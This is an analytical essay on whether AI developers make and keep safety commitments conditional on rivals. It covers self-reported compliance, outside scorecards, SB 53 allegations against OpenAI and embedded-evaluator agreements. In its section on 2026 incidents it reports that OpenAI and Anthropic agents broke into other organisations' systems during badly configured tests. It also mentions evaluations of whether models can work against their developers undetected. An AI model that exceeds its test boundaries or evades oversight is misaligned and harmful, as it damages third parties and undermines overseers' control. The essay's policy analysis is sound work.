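Google DeepMind's condition was the broadest and the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some protections do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify what evidence would count or how many other developers would be enough. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the third version, released in September 2025, which covered more kinds of risk and refined the process for assessing them.

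### What companies say about their own compliance

These conditions are of little use unless developers can find out how their rivals behave, and much of that information comes from the rivals themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short during the first year of its policy, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this created more than minimal risk. It also changed the rule it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Another developer could learn from this report that Anthropic looks for small failures and publishes them, but could not tell whether it would publish a large one.

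Anthropic now issues a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report may leave out the 30 days before its publication. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard just after one report's cut-off date, rivals might not read about it for about seven months. That is almost the longest lag at which pacing could continue in the earlier example with a hazard of 0.12 a year. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

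The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects companies' accounts of how they follow the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct. In 2025 it published questionnaire answers from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers can compare what the others claim to do, but the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and careless companies can fill in the same questionnaire.

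### What outsiders have graded

The most detailed outside study of a shared commitment examines the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the commitment to test models by attacking them became three indicators, which covered internal tests, external tests and the range of risks tested. They then searched for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator the evidence supported.

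The average score was 53 per cent, with a range from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These grades measure disclosure more than compliance. A company that protected its weights well but told nobody would score zero, even though secrecy about security can be sensible and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the zeros also reflect promises that fit the company poorly, since several signatories mostly do not develop models and have few weights to protect. A rival could not safely treat the zeros as proof that companies had violated their commitments or that nothing was wrong.

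The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. The automated part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first seven companies did not sign until July, so a company could earn points for something it did before it made any commitment. Earlier signatories scored higher, but they also had more time, and Apple had signed only five months before the study's cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, took the top six places. Joining may have helped them, or this may be another selection effect.

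The Seoul commitments set a clearer task by requiring signatories to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. By March, ten of the original sixteen had done so, along with two that had joined later. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them scores of 8 to 35 per cent. They calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in the other frameworks.

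That second figure shows how much room developers had to match one another. If every company had kept a promise like Anthropic's to copy a rival's better safeguard, the frameworks should have become more alike, but a single round of grades can't show whether they did. The criteria came from risk management in other industries, so a low score means that a framework is weak by those criteria, not that the company has violated it.

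The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their models and the models' effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The indicators and some of the companies covered had changed, so part of the fall may be due to harder criteria. In the same month, a panel of experts graded eight developers for an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or lower. The panel judged how good each company's practices were, so a company that kept all its commitments could still get a D if it had committed to little.

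### Alleged breaches in California

SB 53 comes closer to testing compliance, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The group claimed that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its framework was ambiguous on the point.

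OpenAI's framework is ambiguous about which models require a report on such safeguards. It requires one when a model has high capabilities in "any of the Tracked Categories", which include hacking. But the requirement appears in a table as the response to long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without direction. It could therefore cover every highly capable model or only those with long-range autonomy. A rival that had promised to comply if OpenAI did would have had to decide for itself which reading was right.

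California sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. By December the case had been open for only a few weeks, and these were still allegations.

Most of the law's incident reports won't help rivals judge one another, because developers send them confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. Starting in 2027, the office is to publish annual summaries, which may show how many serious incidents the industry had but won't identify the companies involved.

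### Weaker promises and careless rivals

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the best-documented case of a developer weakening a commitment while expressing concern about rivals. The company argued that if it paused to add protections while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Less than three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's panel had given several of Anthropic's competitors Ds. The timing is consistent with a developer lowering its commitments after seeing that others do less.

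But Anthropic also says in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company was responding to what it expected its rivals to do, much like the countries in Baliga and Sjöström's model that arm as a precaution. If precaution explains the change, a report that rivals were complying might not have prevented it, because Anthropic would have needed to know whether they would keep complying once compliance became much more expensive.

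*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes another argument for the change besides rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level of danger would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Even a company with no competitors might have wanted to remove that incentive.

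Anthropic and OpenAI have both narrowed commitments without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one of its security standards had to withstand, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. OpenAI's April 2025 update removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Counting every weaker promise as a response to competitors would overestimate how much developers react to one another.

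The same update introduced OpenAI's clause about careless rivals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a way to respond to changes among the leading developers, so OpenAI was preparing for a violation without alleging that one had happened. Formal use of the clause would be unusually good evidence of conditional behaviour, because OpenAI would have to announce publicly which change among developers had led it to lower its safeguards.

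### The incident disclosures of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it during a test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about an Australian government website.

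OpenAI disclosed its incident before Anthropic did, but that order does not establish that OpenAI's candour encouraged Anthropic's. OpenAI's disclosure was not purely voluntary, because the victim had already made the attack public and investigators might have traced it. Anthropic's cases began before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company announced them afterwards. News that a rival's agents had escaped from a test would have given any developer a good reason to search its old test records, and Anthropic could have done so and published the result without caring whether OpenAI was meeting any standard.

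Going second was probably also less damaging to a company's reputation. A company that admits a break-in when nobody else has looks uniquely careless, while one that admits it a week or two after a larger competitor looks typical. The same would follow from Simmons's account of how investors reacted in the currency case. On this explanation, disclosure by one developer makes disclosure by others more likely, but we can't infer from it whether they will be more careful with their next test.

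SB 53 gave both companies another motive by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and many break-ins during tests may not qualify. But a company that finds such a break-in has to decide quickly whether it does, and would not want a regulator to learn of it from someone else.

Changes in conduct would be better evidence of conditional cooperation than disclosures. In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of another kind, according to Free Press Journal. It also promised closer monitoring during development. OpenAI said it made these changes because it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It said they were not solely a response to the Hugging Face break-in.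 Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, mentioned a need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, but the pauses did not depend on any other company's restraint. If OpenAI had been cooperating conditionally, it would likely have asked for something in return or waited to see whether others slowed down.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

The clearest case of one developer publicly matching another came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access and Altman pledged later that day that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company had yet admitted anyone on those terms, so Altman was responding to a promise rather than a record of conduct.

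Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. A sceptical rival would therefore have reason to discount Accenture's findings, even if they turn out to be candid.

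Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work with employee-like access and is to publish the results of its assessments. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, received narrower access to review one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needed the company's approval to publish.

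The terms had been in dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that, according to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic had recently become more open in them. METR's bargaining or the prospect of bad press could explain that change.

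OpenAI's programme had a harder start. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

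On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce would look for gaps in the company's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire would study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research would investigate whether models could work against their developers without being caught. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length, so they can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

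| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI must be told before any substantive talk with staff it has not approved in advance |
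| **Publication** | The company can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | The company can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **What staff say** | METR had asked for private interviews | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

METR and Apollo have fairly similar publishing rights. METR can publicly question a redaction, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and say when OpenAI has refused to attest to something. The main difference is in access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*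 (2026). OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The evidence supports him, since an ordinary employee does not need the company's knowledge or permission before discussing work with most colleagues. OpenAI also offered less than Anthropic, even though Anthropic's terms had been public for a month by mid-November and OpenAI could see what matching them would involve.

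### Did OpenAI respond to Anthropic?

OpenAI's conduct resembles that of the conditional cooperators in Zurich, who gave more when others gave more but usually did not match them in full. If Anthropic now reduced METR's access to the level OpenAI allows, and OpenAI then reduced its own further, evaluation could decline as contributions did in the experiment. But the resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI shares their motive, because a company that wanted only to avoid looking worse than Anthropic would also have made a quick promise and then delivered part of it.

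The pledge is weak evidence that OpenAI sincerely intends to match its rivals. Suppose a sincere developer would have answered Amodei's announcement with a pledge 95 per cent of the time, and one interested only in publicity 80 per cent of the time. Someone who first thought the two equally likely would then put the chance of sincerity at 54 per cent. The terms signed in November were stronger evidence, because a company interested only in publicity would have been less likely to accept them. They committed OpenAI to opening records and admitting researchers who may embarrass it.

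By then, OpenAI had several reasons to sign that did not involve Anthropic. The company said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an investigation of AI companies, and California filed its suit in the same week as the announcement. The Hugging Face attack had also made outside scrutiny more attractive to customers and legislators. Any of these could have led to the programme even if Anthropic had not admitted anyone.

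Anthropic's promise was also unconditional. If it keeps METR on the same terms even though OpenAI gives METR narrower access, that will be consistent with the promise. If it cuts METR's access, it might be reciprocating OpenAI's restrictions, or it might be responding to a leak or a disagreement over redactions. Outsiders probably couldn't tell which unless Anthropic explained its decision.

There is also no comparison group. To isolate the effect of Anthropic's announcement, a researcher would need a similar developer that faced the same incidents, regulators and newspapers but didn't know about the announcement. Every leading developer learned of it on the same weekend. Meta comes closest to being an exception, because Zuckerberg has rejected coordination on safety standards. But he also signed the accord, so if Meta had an outside auditor, that would not show what a company does without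 a rival's example. If it had none, that might only reflect his views.

A better test would need a change that affects one company for reasons specific to that company. For instance, a court in the California case might order OpenAI to give evaluators free access to its staff. No regulator would have asked Anthropic for anything new, and no new incident would have alarmed it. If Anthropic then widened access for its own less trusted evaluators, such as SecureBio, it would most likely be responding to OpenAI.
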